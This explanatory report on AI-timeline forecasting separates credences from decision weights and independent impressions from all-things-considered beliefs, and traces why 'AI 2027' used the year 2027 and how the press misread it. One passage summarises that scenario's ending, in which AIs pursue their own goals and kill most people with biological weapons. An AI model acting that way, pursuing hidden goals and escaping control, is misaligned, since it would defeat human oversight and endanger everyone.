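# Reporting credences separately from decision weights in AI forecasts

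## Credences, decision weights and how one can turn into the other

People who study advanced AI often publish their timelines, meaning their probabilities for when AI will reach some level of ability. They also use those timelines to decide which job to take, which research to fund, or whether a two-year degree is worth the time. But someone may think artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) is unlikely to arrive in the next few years and still spend most of their effort preparing for it to arrive that soon. The probability and the share of effort both look like percentages attached to the same event, so listeners easily mistake one for the other. Forecasters have a few reporting conventions meant to prevent this.

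A researcher might give AGI before 2029 a 20% chance and still plan mostly for it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a conversation between the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, but they agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

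Planning around a one-in-five chance can be reasonable. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but the mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as if it certainly will. An evacuation plan helps very little in a quiet year and a great deal if the volcano erupts, so the mayor should spend a disproportionate amount of time preparing for an eruption, even though it is unlikely.

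### The weighting formula and its inverse

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, given everything they know. A scenario's leverage is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if that scenario came true. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the two as separate questions. It sets aside the probability of each timeline and examines the expected impact conditional on that timeline.

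That note's appendix estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is fully automated by 2027. A person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start work at once could do this, but thinks funders probably have more leverage in the 2035 case, because large sums take years to spend well.

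So leverage depends on the person and the kind of work as much as on the scenario. Delaney concludes in *What timelines to act on* that staff at leading AI developers should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if their credences are identical.

Credence and leverage together give the decision weight, the share a scenario gets in someone's planning. For scenario *i*, with credence p_i and leverage L_i:

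w_i = p_i L_i / Σ_j p_j L_j

The denominator sums over all the scenarios, so the shares add up to one. Suppose the researcher thinks her work would do three times as much good if AGI came early as it would if AGI came late. The early scenario scores 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 and the late one scores 0.80 × 1 = 0.8, so the early scenario's weight is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%.

That is more than double her credence but still short of "mostly". With a credence of 20%, the early scenario gets over half the weight only if its leverage is more than four times that of the alternative. So people who plan mostly for an outcome they call unlikely are committed to a fairly strong and disputable claim about leverage. Delaney lists the usual reasons for it, which are that fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and that today's companies and methods are easier to plan around. He also lists reasons against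 it, such as the seniority that people early in their careers would gain in a longer run-up. He comes down slightly on the side of short timelines.

The formula also assumes that returns diminish, with each doubling of effort on a scenario adding the same benefit. Under that assumption, the best plan is to split effort in proportion to the products of credence and leverage. If every extra hour did as much good as the last, the best plan would instead put all the hours on the scenario with the highest product, which in the example is the late one, at 0.8 against 0.6. The assumption seems a fair first approximation for research and policy work, where early efforts usually capture the easiest gains.

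A reader who sees only the weight can work back to the credence by dividing the leverage out again:

p_i = (w_i / L_i) / Σ_j (w_j / L_j)

A decision weight of 43% and a published leverage of three imply a credence of 20%. If the leverage isn't published, the reader can't recover the credence, because the same 43% fits a credence of 27% if the author had a leverage of two in mind and 13% if it was five. Someone who believes they could do nothing useful if AGI arrived next year will give that scenario a weight of zero whatever its probability, so the reader can't recover the probability even if the leverage is published.

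Economists know this problem from the study of bets. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers what an observer can learn from the bets of a Mr. Smith, whose wife faces a dangerous operation. In one version, he thinks success and failure equally likely but would enjoy money half as much if she died. He therefore bets as though success were twice as likely as failure, and an observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way concludes that he puts success at 67%. The general result, which Baccelli takes from earlier work by Edi Karni, has the same algebra as the weighting formula. Multiplying each probability by any positive number, rescaling the results to sum to 1, and dividing the corresponding values by the same numbers leaves the person's choices unchanged, so choices reveal only the product of probability and value.

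*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) uses "decision weights" to mean the distorted stand-ins for probabilities that describe how people actually choose. These are generally lower than the corresponding probabilities, except when the probabilities are small. In this report, decision weights are instead the result of a deliberate calculation.

### Drift

Suppose the researcher tells a meeting that 43% of her planning goes to AGI before 2029, and a colleague misremembers this as a 43% probability and adopts it. The colleague agrees that leverage is three times higher in the early scenario, and so calculates a decision weight of 69%. If somebody then mistakes the 69% for a probability and weights it again, the result is 87%, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

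A stated credence drifts when it moves toward the decision weight without new evidence. In odds, the researcher's 20% is 1 to 4, and each round triples the first number, giving 3 to 4, then 9 to 4, then 27 to 4. Updating on real evidence with Bayes' rule works the same way. An observation three times as likely if AGI comes early as if it comes late should move a person from 20% to 43%. Mistaking a weight for a credence is, in effect, treating the usefulness of one's work in a scenario as evidence that the scenario will happen.

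People rarely do this calculation explicitly, and three exact rounds of it would be unusual in practice. Decision weights seem more likely to turn into credences in looser ways, such as through emphasis. Ord observes that both AI enthusiasts and people worried about catastrophe talk a great deal about transformation within a few years because it would be enormous if true and has a decent chance of being true, not because they expect it. Listeners who hear mainly about early AGI can reasonably conclude that the speakers find it probable.

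Decision weights can also turn into credences through deference, which means changing one's belief because of what others believe. If the researcher's credence is 20%, and she hears colleagues quote their 43% planning shares as if they were forecasts and moves halfway toward them, her credence becomes 31%. Her own planning weight then rises to 58%, which she may quote to the next person. The only unreasonable step is misreading the planning shares as forecasts.

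A third possibility is that the 20% already reflects the stakes, even if no one misreads it. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed psychological evidence against the assumption that people can judge how likely an outcome is separately from how much it matters. AI forecasters may also be unable to separate the two.

Drift can also run toward later dates. For a student whose work would count for only a third as much if AGI came early, a 20% credence in early AGI gives a decision weight of 8%. If the student then mistakes that weight for a credence and adjusts it again, it falls to 3%. A community made up largely of such people could become complacent in the same way.

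### Median, mode and the single year

Most timelines reach the public as a single year, which can leave readers unsure whether it is the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but AI timelines are usually skewed, with a hump in the near future and a long thin tail of later years, so the median usually falls later than the mode.

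| Year | Chance it happens that year | Chance it has happened by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 5% | 60% |
| 2032–2071 | 1% each year | 100% |

The mode is 2028, the median is 2030, and the mean, pulled later by the tail, is about 2038. A person with these beliefs could truthfully name 2028 as the most likely year while thinking there is a 70% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2028.

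Real forecasts have this shape. Ord's essay for Forethought reports Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median was 2030. The middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord says the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came from a year that had once been Kokotajlo's median. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 explains that, by the time it was published, 2027 was the authors' most likely year but their medians were somewhat later.

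Planning dates add to the confusion. Delaney suggests acting on 30th-percentile timelines, the date by which the event is 30% likely to have happened, as a rough way of leaning toward the early scenarios. In the table, that date is also 2028. So "2028" might be someone's most likely year or the year they have chosen to prepare for, and a listener who takes it for a median will be two years too early. Confusing a mode with a median differs from drift because it doesn't involve leverage, but with a skewed distribution both errors shift the date in the same direction.

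### Three conventions and three questions

The most direct remedy is to print the credence and the decision weight side by side, preferably with the leverage that connects them, so that a reader can check the conversion from the weight back to the credence. Trevor Levin did this for AI timelines in the newsletter Multiplier and included the leverage multipliers.

A separate convention for handling deference distinguishes a forecaster's independent impression from their all-things-considered view. The independent impression is what they would believe if they gave no weight to the mere fact that others disagree. The all-things-considered view is their credence after weighing other people's opinions and the possible errors of their own models. Stating the two separately lets colleagues pool the impressions without counting the same opinion several times. Usage varies, and the AI Futures Project's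 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses "all-things-considered" for forecasts that include the forecasters' adjustments to their model's output.

The remaining convention is to label betting odds with what the bettor actually believes and why the odds differ. As Mr. Smith's wagers show, odds depend on what the money is worth to the bettor in each outcome, as well as on how likely the bettor thinks each outcome is. Someone who expects to have no use for savings after AGI may accept odds that look nothing like their beliefs. Without the label, readers may take the odds for the most honest kind of probability because the bettor has staked money on them.

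Whether any of this works has to be judged case by case, using the same questions each time. Did the forecaster follow the convention? Did readers understand it, or was the forecast reduced to one unlabeled number in headlines and retellings? Did the credence stay the same when the evidence had not changed?

The last of these is the hardest to answer, because it takes at least two dated statements by the same person about the same event, and some account of what that person learned in between. In the autumn of 2026, a great deal changed between such statements. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that three months of watching AI progress led him to move his date to 2030 or sooner. His reasons include what METR, an independent evaluation organisation,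 concluded after three months inside the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes many other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, revising their timelines after the same METR report.

Those are updates, whether or not a reader finds the reasons good. If a forecaster's number went from 20% to 43% over a quiet month, with a new enthusiasm for short-timeline projects and no new argument, that would be drift. But a forecaster who drifted during that autumn could have cited plenty of real news, and to outsiders the drift would have looked much like an update.

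## Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

Knowing how much of a forecaster's estimate came from other people helps distinguish an update from drift. The convention for tracking this predates the debate over AI timelines and came out of a discussion of psychology experiments.

In April 2008, contributors to the group blog Overcoming Bias discussed Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which volunteers judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. A quarter of the volunteers never went along with the group, and only 32% of the answers were wrong. In *Conformity Questions* (2008), the programmer Hal Finney was dismayed that they had conformed so little. He argued that if eight people say your perceptions are wrong, they are usually right.

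Rolf Nelson, commenting on the blog, complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thought before taking others' opinions into account. Finney asked for one the same day in a second post, *Naming Beliefs* (2008). EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a short history of the idea, credits the phrase that caught on to Eliezer Yudkowsky, though readers also proposed "first impression" and "uncorrected impression" and never formally settled on a term.

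### Information cascades

Finney wanted people to defer, but he also saw a use for the opinions they would hold without deferring. He gave the example of a group guessing how many beans are in a jar. If people write down their guesses, their errors are partly independent and tend to cancel in the average. If they call out their guesses in turn, everyone after the first speaker shifts their guess toward the earlier ones, and the answers become less accurate.

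The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose four forecasters all start at 50% on some claim. Ana finds evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she moves to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Ben has found nothing, but he trusts Ana and also says 67%. Chloe, who has also found nothing, hears two people say 67%, takes them for two separate discoveries, multiplies the odds and says 80%. Dev hears all three, multiplies again (2 × 2 × 4) and says 94%, although the group has only one piece of evidence, which justified 67%. If they had reported their independent impressions, Dev would have heard 67%, 50% and 50%, and ended up at 67%.

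Deference can also hide contrary evidence. If Ben had found evidence as strong as Ana's but pointing the other way, his independent impression would be 33%. After hearing Ana, his all-things-considered belief would be 50%. If he reported only that belief, Chloe would think he had found nothing and conclude 67%, even though the two findings together support 50%.

This is an information cascade. People defer to reports that already reflect deference to others, and new evidence has less and less effect on what anyone says. Nobody in the example lied, and Chloe could have avoided her mistake by asking Ben where his number came from. That would be harder in a field of several hundred people who read each other's forecasts and meet at the same conferences.

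Cascades can happen even when no one states a belief. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling out a questionnaire. Among participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Each person saw the others staying calm and took it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### From hand-washing to Aird's norms

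Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk took up Nelson's suggestion in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that grew out of Overcoming Bias. They were looking for habits that limit the spread of bad beliefs, as hand-washing limits the spread of germs, even when people can't tell which of their beliefs are bad. They considered passing on only what you have checked yourself, but people can check so little that this would be extremely limiting. They thought using separate words for "impressions" and "beliefs" was a promising way to keep learning from other people without circular evidence.

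The habit of separating impressions from all-things-considered beliefs caught on slowly. *What epistemic hygiene norms should there be?* (2012) still listed it as a proposal, and the EA Forum dates its revival to around 2017, when Katja Grace, of the forecasting group AI Impacts, wrote several posts that used it. Grace suggested keeping separate track records for impressions. Listeners are supposed to use a track record to decide how much weight to give someone, and a record of all-things-considered beliefs mixes that person's judgment with the judgment of whoever they deferred to. She also explained that people seldom volunteer their impressions because, if your impression differs from your belief, you already suspect the impression is wrong, and sharing it might make you look bad.

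Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction that year between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". He argued that your final belief should be whatever an idealized expert consensus implies, however strong your own convictions. If people defer this much, it matters even more that they report their impressions, since otherwise there is nothing to build the consensus from.

Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) sets out a few norms for handling the two kinds of belief. Aird tries to track both his independent impression and his all-things-considered belief, to say which one he is reporting, and to feel comfortable reporting his impression even when people with more expertise disagree. He makes decisions using the all-things-considered belief. For example, his impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might well be more likely than human extinction, but few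 people who had thought hard about such risks agreed. He therefore moved his all-things-considered belief toward their view and chose his research accordingly, but still mentioned his impression occasionally so that the community wouldn't become too uniform or too certain. Other people's reasons, as far as he knows them, can still shape the impression itself.

### Two numbers for AI timelines

Kokotajlo gave both an independent impression and an all-things-considered belief in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagined that every computer became 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, faster in 2016, and asked how likely it was that transformative AI would then have appeared by the end of 2020. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. On his "inside view" alone, his answer would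 have been 99%, which he called obviously overconfident. He lowered it to 90% to allow for unknown unknowns and the judgment of others.

Kokotajlo chose the question because the answer feeds directly into a timelines model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose best guess corresponded to about 50%. He calculated that someone who said 80% instead should, all else equal, have a median about ten years earlier than hers, around 2040 rather than 2050. Some people told him that 80% or more seemed right to them, but that they would say 50% because things usually turn out harder than they look. By his calculation, the choice of which belief to report would shift their median by about a decade.

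The post included a poll that asked readers for their inside views and their all-things-considered views. Kokotajlo had expected many answers around 10% or 20% and even more around 50%, but he reported in the comments that everyone agreed with him. He later wrote that respondents' inside views implied notably shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views, which he offered as weak evidence that cascades were making people's timelines too long. The forecaster he was answering feared a cascade in the other direction, because short timelines were gaining followers with almost no solid public defence.

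The poll is weak evidence for either side. The respondents had just read Kokotajlo's five descriptions of what people could build with that much computing power. He also soon found a few people who answered below 80% on every version of the question. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the risks of power-seeking AI, gave a probability of about 65%.

For the poll's "inside view", Kokotajlo asked readers to set aside unknown unknowns and their own biases as well as other people's disagreement. Someone who lowers their estimate from 99% to 90% because they may have missed something hasn't deferred to anyone. The gap between a respondent's two answers therefore combines caution and deference, and only the deference could contribute to a cascade.

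Forecasters can also show how much of a forecast is borrowed by publishing how they weighted their sources. One self-described non-expert, who spent about 40 hours forecasting transformative AI, gave 20% of the weight to their own inside view, adjusted for likely biases. They gave 40% to an "outside view", built largely from other people's forecasts and models, with similar adjustments, and another 40% to the outside view without them. The result was about a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 20% by 2050.

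A reader who knows how the forecast was put together can check whether any evidence was counted twice. The inside view used a version of Cotra's model. The outside view gave 7% of its weight to a forecast by Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described his own timelines as like Cotra's with exceptions, so her judgment may have been counted again through his. The forecaster admitted that the same community had heavily influenced both views, so the 20/40/40 split is a less precise measure of deference than it appears.

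Some readers still mistook an inside-view number for an overall belief. The calculation included a 57% chance that AGI would not affect the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One commenter found this very hard to believe and thought even 10% would be a stretch. Another asked why the forecaster deferred so heavily on dates and so little on impact. The forecaster replied that the 57% was an input to the inside view and added a note to the post saying it was not an overall belief.

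The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt follows the convention more loosely. In a 2026 reply to Forethought's essay on broad timelines, he argued that most people should focus on short ones. He explained in a footnote that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades". He wrote that deferring fully would make his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but would also raise his probability of very short timelines. He didn't think the choice made much difference.

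A number partway between an independent impression and an all-things-considered belief is awkward to use. A colleague who pools it as an independent impression will double-count some of other people's opinions, and one who adopts it as Greenblatt's all-things-considered belief will have a median slightly too early. The footnote mostly corrects for this by giving the direction and rough size of the gap, but people who repeat the probabilities are likely to omit the footnote.

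### How independent an impression can be

In a comment on *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, Hanson (2009) thought marking direct and indirect evidence was the post's most promising concrete suggestion. But indirectness comes in degrees, and he asked where the cutoff would be. If he has just looked something up in an encyclopedia, and someone else vaguely remembers looking it up long ago, does each have an impression or a belief?

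Salamon and Rayhawk counted as impressions only what rests on evidence a person has verified. This is a serious problem in AI forecasting, because most forecasters read benchmark results that somebody else measured and so would have very few impressions. Aird's definition works better because it counts encyclopedias and benchmark results as evidence, and a forecaster sets aside only other people's opinions on the question itself. Some cases are still unclear. For example, when an AI company employee says that the newest model feels close to replacing junior staff, the statement is partly an observation and partly a forecast.

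Forecasters could also use more than two categories. Another commenter on the 2009 post mentioned Eastern Pomo, a language in which verbs take one of four endings, depending on whether the speaker knows something directly, sensed it without seeing it, inferred it or heard it from others. An AI forecaster could give the same kind of information by adding a sentence about where its number came from.

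Aird's looser definition still has a problem if Ana gives Ben her evidence as well as her number. If Ben finds the evidence convincing, his impression also becomes 67%, which the definition allows. When Chloe hears two independent impressions of 67%, she may still multiply their odds and arrive at 80%. The convention stops people from counting an opinion twice, but they can still count a shared argument twice unless they also say what their impressions rest on. The stricter 2009 definition would have prevented this, but it would have left most people with nothing to report.

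Greenblatt writes in his footnote that he finds it hard to remove deference entirely, because his views come from talking to a wide range of people. In the comments on Aird's post, one reader wondered whether the two beliefs would "bleed into each other", and another thought it would be hard to keep them apart for long.

AI forecasters are in especially close contact. In August 2025, the day after a conversation with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's view and put his own median at the end of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's record of his medians. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers with similar hands-on experience. Similar dates from these three people therefore amount to fewer than three independent opinions, even if each of them labels their number carefully.

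One of Aird's commenters suggested a division of labour in which people who mainly contribute opinions, rather than, say, manage a fund, would concentrate on evidence about how things work and partly ignore what others think. Their beliefs would become worse guides to their own decisions but more useful to everyone else.

### "Inside view" and "outside view"

Forecasters often say "inside view" when they mean an independent impression, as Kokotajlo did in his poll. A few months later, in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he asked people to stop using both "inside view" and "outside view." "Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, which ignores the details of a case and predicts it from the statistics of similar past cases. Kokotajlo listed other things he had heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating trends, correcting for bias, trusting expert surveys, and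 doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's timelines model appeared both on this list and on his list of things people called the inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and he thought the other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference class forecasting.

Deference was also on both lists, with deference to the many counted as an outside view and deference to a trusted few as an inside view. A person reporting their inside view might therefore be repeating the opinions of a few people they trust. Kokotajlo recommended "independent impression" for a view formed without deference, and "it seems to me that" for one that also leaves out corrections for your own biases. His poll had not distinguished the two.

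One reviewer thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. The reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions, and that it would be enough to ask speakers what they meant. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger version. Another reader kept using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms.

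That last distinction seems real and useful, but it has little to do with deference. As Aird noted when a commenter suggested the name "inside beliefs", an independent impression can rest on outside-view reasoning. For example, someone might forecast AGI from the history of earlier technologies without asking anyone's opinion. So "inside view" is a poor label for a credence formed without deference.

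### Acting on impressions

One commenter disagreed with Aird's advice to act on the all-things-considered belief, arguing that people should often let their impressions guide their work. Suppose seven of ten researchers have the impression that AGI will come late and three that it will come early. If they each act on their own impression, their work roughly matches the spread of opinion. If they all defer to the majority and prepare for the more likely outcome, nobody prepares for early AGI. The commenter added that people understand their own views in more detail than the ones they defer to, and may find their own more motivating.

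Aird accepted the last two points but not the first. People differ in what they are good at. Alice may think X matters most but be far better suited to Y, while Bob, whose judgment she trusts, thinks Y matters most. Both might be happier with the results if Alice works on Y and Bob works on X. People who share a belief also don't all have to work on the same scenario. Ten people who all think early AGI is 30% likely can still divide their effort. The commenter replied that they would also need to know how the effort is currently divided.

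Aird seems to have the stronger argument about deference, but neither rule accounts for leverage. If work on early AGI does three times as much good as work on later AGI, a 30% credence gives early AGI a decision weight of 56%. That is nearly twice the share it would get if people acted on their impressions. Matching effort to opinion is right only if leverage is equal across the scenarios.

### What the convention does about drift

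The independent impression and the all-things-considered belief are both credences, so a forecaster can report both accurately without showing how much weight they give an outcome when planning. This is easy to miss because "all things considered" sounds as though it includes how much is at stake. A decision weight is a third number and needs its own label.

The convention offers some protection when drift spreads through deference. The researcher who mistook her colleagues' planning shares for forecasts moved from 20% to 31%. If she had kept her independent impression separate, she could have seen that the 11-point increase came entirely from other people and asked them what their numbers meant. Reporting the 20% would also have kept her from passing the error on. Her own plans would still have gone wrong, because under Aird's norms she should act on the 31%.

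The convention doesn't help if the impression itself drifts. Someone who spends every working day planning for AGI in 2028 may find that scenario easier to imagine over time, and come to think it more likely without deferring to anyone. They would honestly report the higher number as their independent impression, and colleagues would give it extra weight because it was labeled independent.

A dated record of a person's impressions, with reasons for each change, would make this kind of drift easier to spot. Kokotajlo's answers to the +12 OOMs question are a small example, although he tracked his overall credence rather than his independent impression. After talking to people who disagreed, he lowered it from 90% to 80%, partly because the trend of AI systems improving steadily with scale might break, or long tasks might need far more training than he had assumed. He also grudgingly gave a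 little weight to outside experts' opinions. These reasons are all about whether the AI would work or whose judgment to trust, and none is about how much his own work would matter if it did.

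## The year in AI 2027 and what its authors believed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, his best-known forecast. It is a detailed story about the next few years of AI. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, its AIs take over its research, and by December it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing China, its AIs pursue goals of their own, and in mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to safer methods and keeps control of its AIs. A panel beside the text shows forecasts, and five appendices cover timelines, takeoff speed, computing power, the AIs' goals and security.

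None of the authors had a median of 2027 when the story came out. Kokotajlo's was 2028, Eli Lifland's was 2031, and the rest of the team's fell in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Why the story takes place in 2027

The authors began drafting in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland recalls Kokotajlo's reasoning. Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require many steps and noticing and correcting mistakes. He thought companies had done little training on such tasks, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also couldn't think of a benchmark that would still be hard for AI after 2027.

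The published timelines appendix came after the year was chosen, which surprised people who had assumed that the authors built a model and then wrote a story to fit its output. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo explained that he and Lifland had worked on the scenario and the research in parallel for months. The year came from his own median, which he based partly on a very crude early version of one of the appendix's models.

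The finished modelling then weakened the case for 2027. In February 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his median had moved to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. The team considered moving the whole story back by about a year but decided against it because, Kokotajlo wrote, the rewrite would have been slow and the later date "didn't really change any of the implications". He added that they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

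Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, was blunter in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

Lifland gave further reasons in 2026, when a reader on the EA Forum asked why the authors hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030. He said the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, and he thought giving one person the final say was better than design by committee. He also thought he had given some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he wasn't sure that this was decisive. He said the team had not explicitly considered how well the scenario would spread. In hindsight, he thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own median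 and Kokotajlo's.

Only some of these reasons are about probability. The claim that 2027 was the most likely year is about when AGI will arrive. The claim that a one-year delay wouldn't change the implications is about what people should do, and the wish to warn people that AGI could come soon is about how much is at stake. The effort of rewriting is unrelated to all three. A reader who sees "2027" on the cover can't tell how much each reason contributed, just as a reader who sees a 43% planning share can't work out the credence without knowing the leverage.

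Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means the team saw roughly a 20% chance that things would go at least that fast. Delaney suggested planning around the date by which AGI is 30% likely. So for most of the team, 2027 was closer to a year they might prepare for than to the year they expected.

In the foreword, however, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and a footnote denied that they were mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The denial is believable, since they plainly didn't want the story to come true. But Lifland's comment suggests that the team did mix prediction with warning a little. The effect was probably small. The year was Kokotajlo's honest median when he chose it, and the team seems to have kept it mostly because of the work rewriting would have taken.

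### A most likely year and a story of most likely steps

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, working out what would probably happen next. Several readers pointed out that a scenario written this way tends to place events too early, even if every step is the most likely one.

Suppose a project has three stages, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking three. If every stage takes its most likely time, the project ends after three years, but the chance of that is only 12.5% because all three stages have to go quickly. The most likely total is five years, at 28.5%, and the median is also five. Managers know this as the planning fallacy. One EA Forum commenter gave a similar example of a project whose listed steps add up to four months but that you would sensibly expect to take six, and argued that the four-month version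 is still more useful to show a colleague who wants to check your reasoning.

"Mode" could mean the single most likely year or the year reached by a chain of most likely steps, and the second is usually earlier. When a commenter said that the scenario was faster than even the authors' mode, one of the authors replied that it was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028. If that's right, the step-by-step method moved the scenario earlier by a year at most. Lifland worried that the method would also make the story too normal. If something crazy has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it.

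### Where the authors labelled the year

The foreword to AI 2027 called the scenario "our best guess". A footnote said that "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". The footnote gave no dates and referred readers to the timelines appendix.

The appendix gave dates for a different milestone. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in early 2027. After adjusting for factors outside their models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. The table had no row for Kokotajlo, although the story's year was based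 on his beliefs rather than those of the forecasters listed. He later said, from memory, that the site probably never stated his median of 2028, because other people wrote the appendix.

The appendix also described 2027 as one of the most likely years in all of its models. FutureSearch agreed, according to Schwarz in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, even though its median was six years later. People with medians of 2028 and 2033 can share a mode because the mode doesn't measure how much probability lies in the long tail after it. So the label in the footnote was accurate, but it didn't show whether the authors thought the story had a 40% or a 10% chance of coming true on schedule.

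Alexander's launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", was much clearer. When he addressed whether the team really expected things to move this fast, his answer was "Sort of no". He gave Kokotajlo's median, explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, and added that other team members had later medians. But the post was on Alexander's blog, so people who went straight to the scenario would have missed it. Kokotajlo also posted about the difference on LessWrong and Twitter, and explained it in an interview with the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose. He wrote that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

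However, AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a role-playing exercise that starts in April 2027 of the story because this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The page's reasons are that governments probably won't have intervened by then and that security at AI companies will probably still be too weak to stop China. The team seems to have meant that the situation was predictable, not the month, but the sentence is easy to read as confidence in the date.

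Mowshowitz, whom the same page thanks for feedback on drafts, misdated the change in Kokotajlo's median. He wrote in 2025 that Kokotajlo had moved it from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo replied that he had moved it before publication, when it was too late to rewrite everything.

Soon after the launch, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast because it left out delays that are individually unlikely, though some always happen. The researcher wished the authors had said so more prominently, rather than in places like the first footnote.

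In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than the scenario. He said the authors' timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still, and that he was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He gave no probability for 2027 in the post, but Lifland said on AXRP that Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was about 20%. The team also added its note on modes and medians to the foreword that November.

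### The January 2026 headlines

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new forecasting model released at the end of December, reported that improvements to the modelling had moved the team's median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later. Journalists treated the release as a retreat, and within a month Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague published a list of errors they found in the coverage.

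The first error, which the AI Futures Project attributed to the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror*, was to suggest that the authors had been confident about 2027. *Inc.* went furthest, opening its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain is still working on its third generation of AI agents that month. Humanity dies more than three years later, and only in one of the two endings.

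The second error was comparing an old mode with a new median, or with something close to one. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Mirror* compared the scenario's 2027 date with the new model's output when every input takes its median value. The *Post* also compared it with the new medians Kokotajlo had given on Twitter. The authors' modes were earlier than their medians, so this comparison would show a delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

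The third error was attributing the forecast to the wrong person. The model's website displayed results based on Lifland's inputs by default, and four newspapers reported them as Kokotajlo's. *Inc.* made the same error when it wrote that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence for 2034, though the authors didn't list it under this heading.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
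|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
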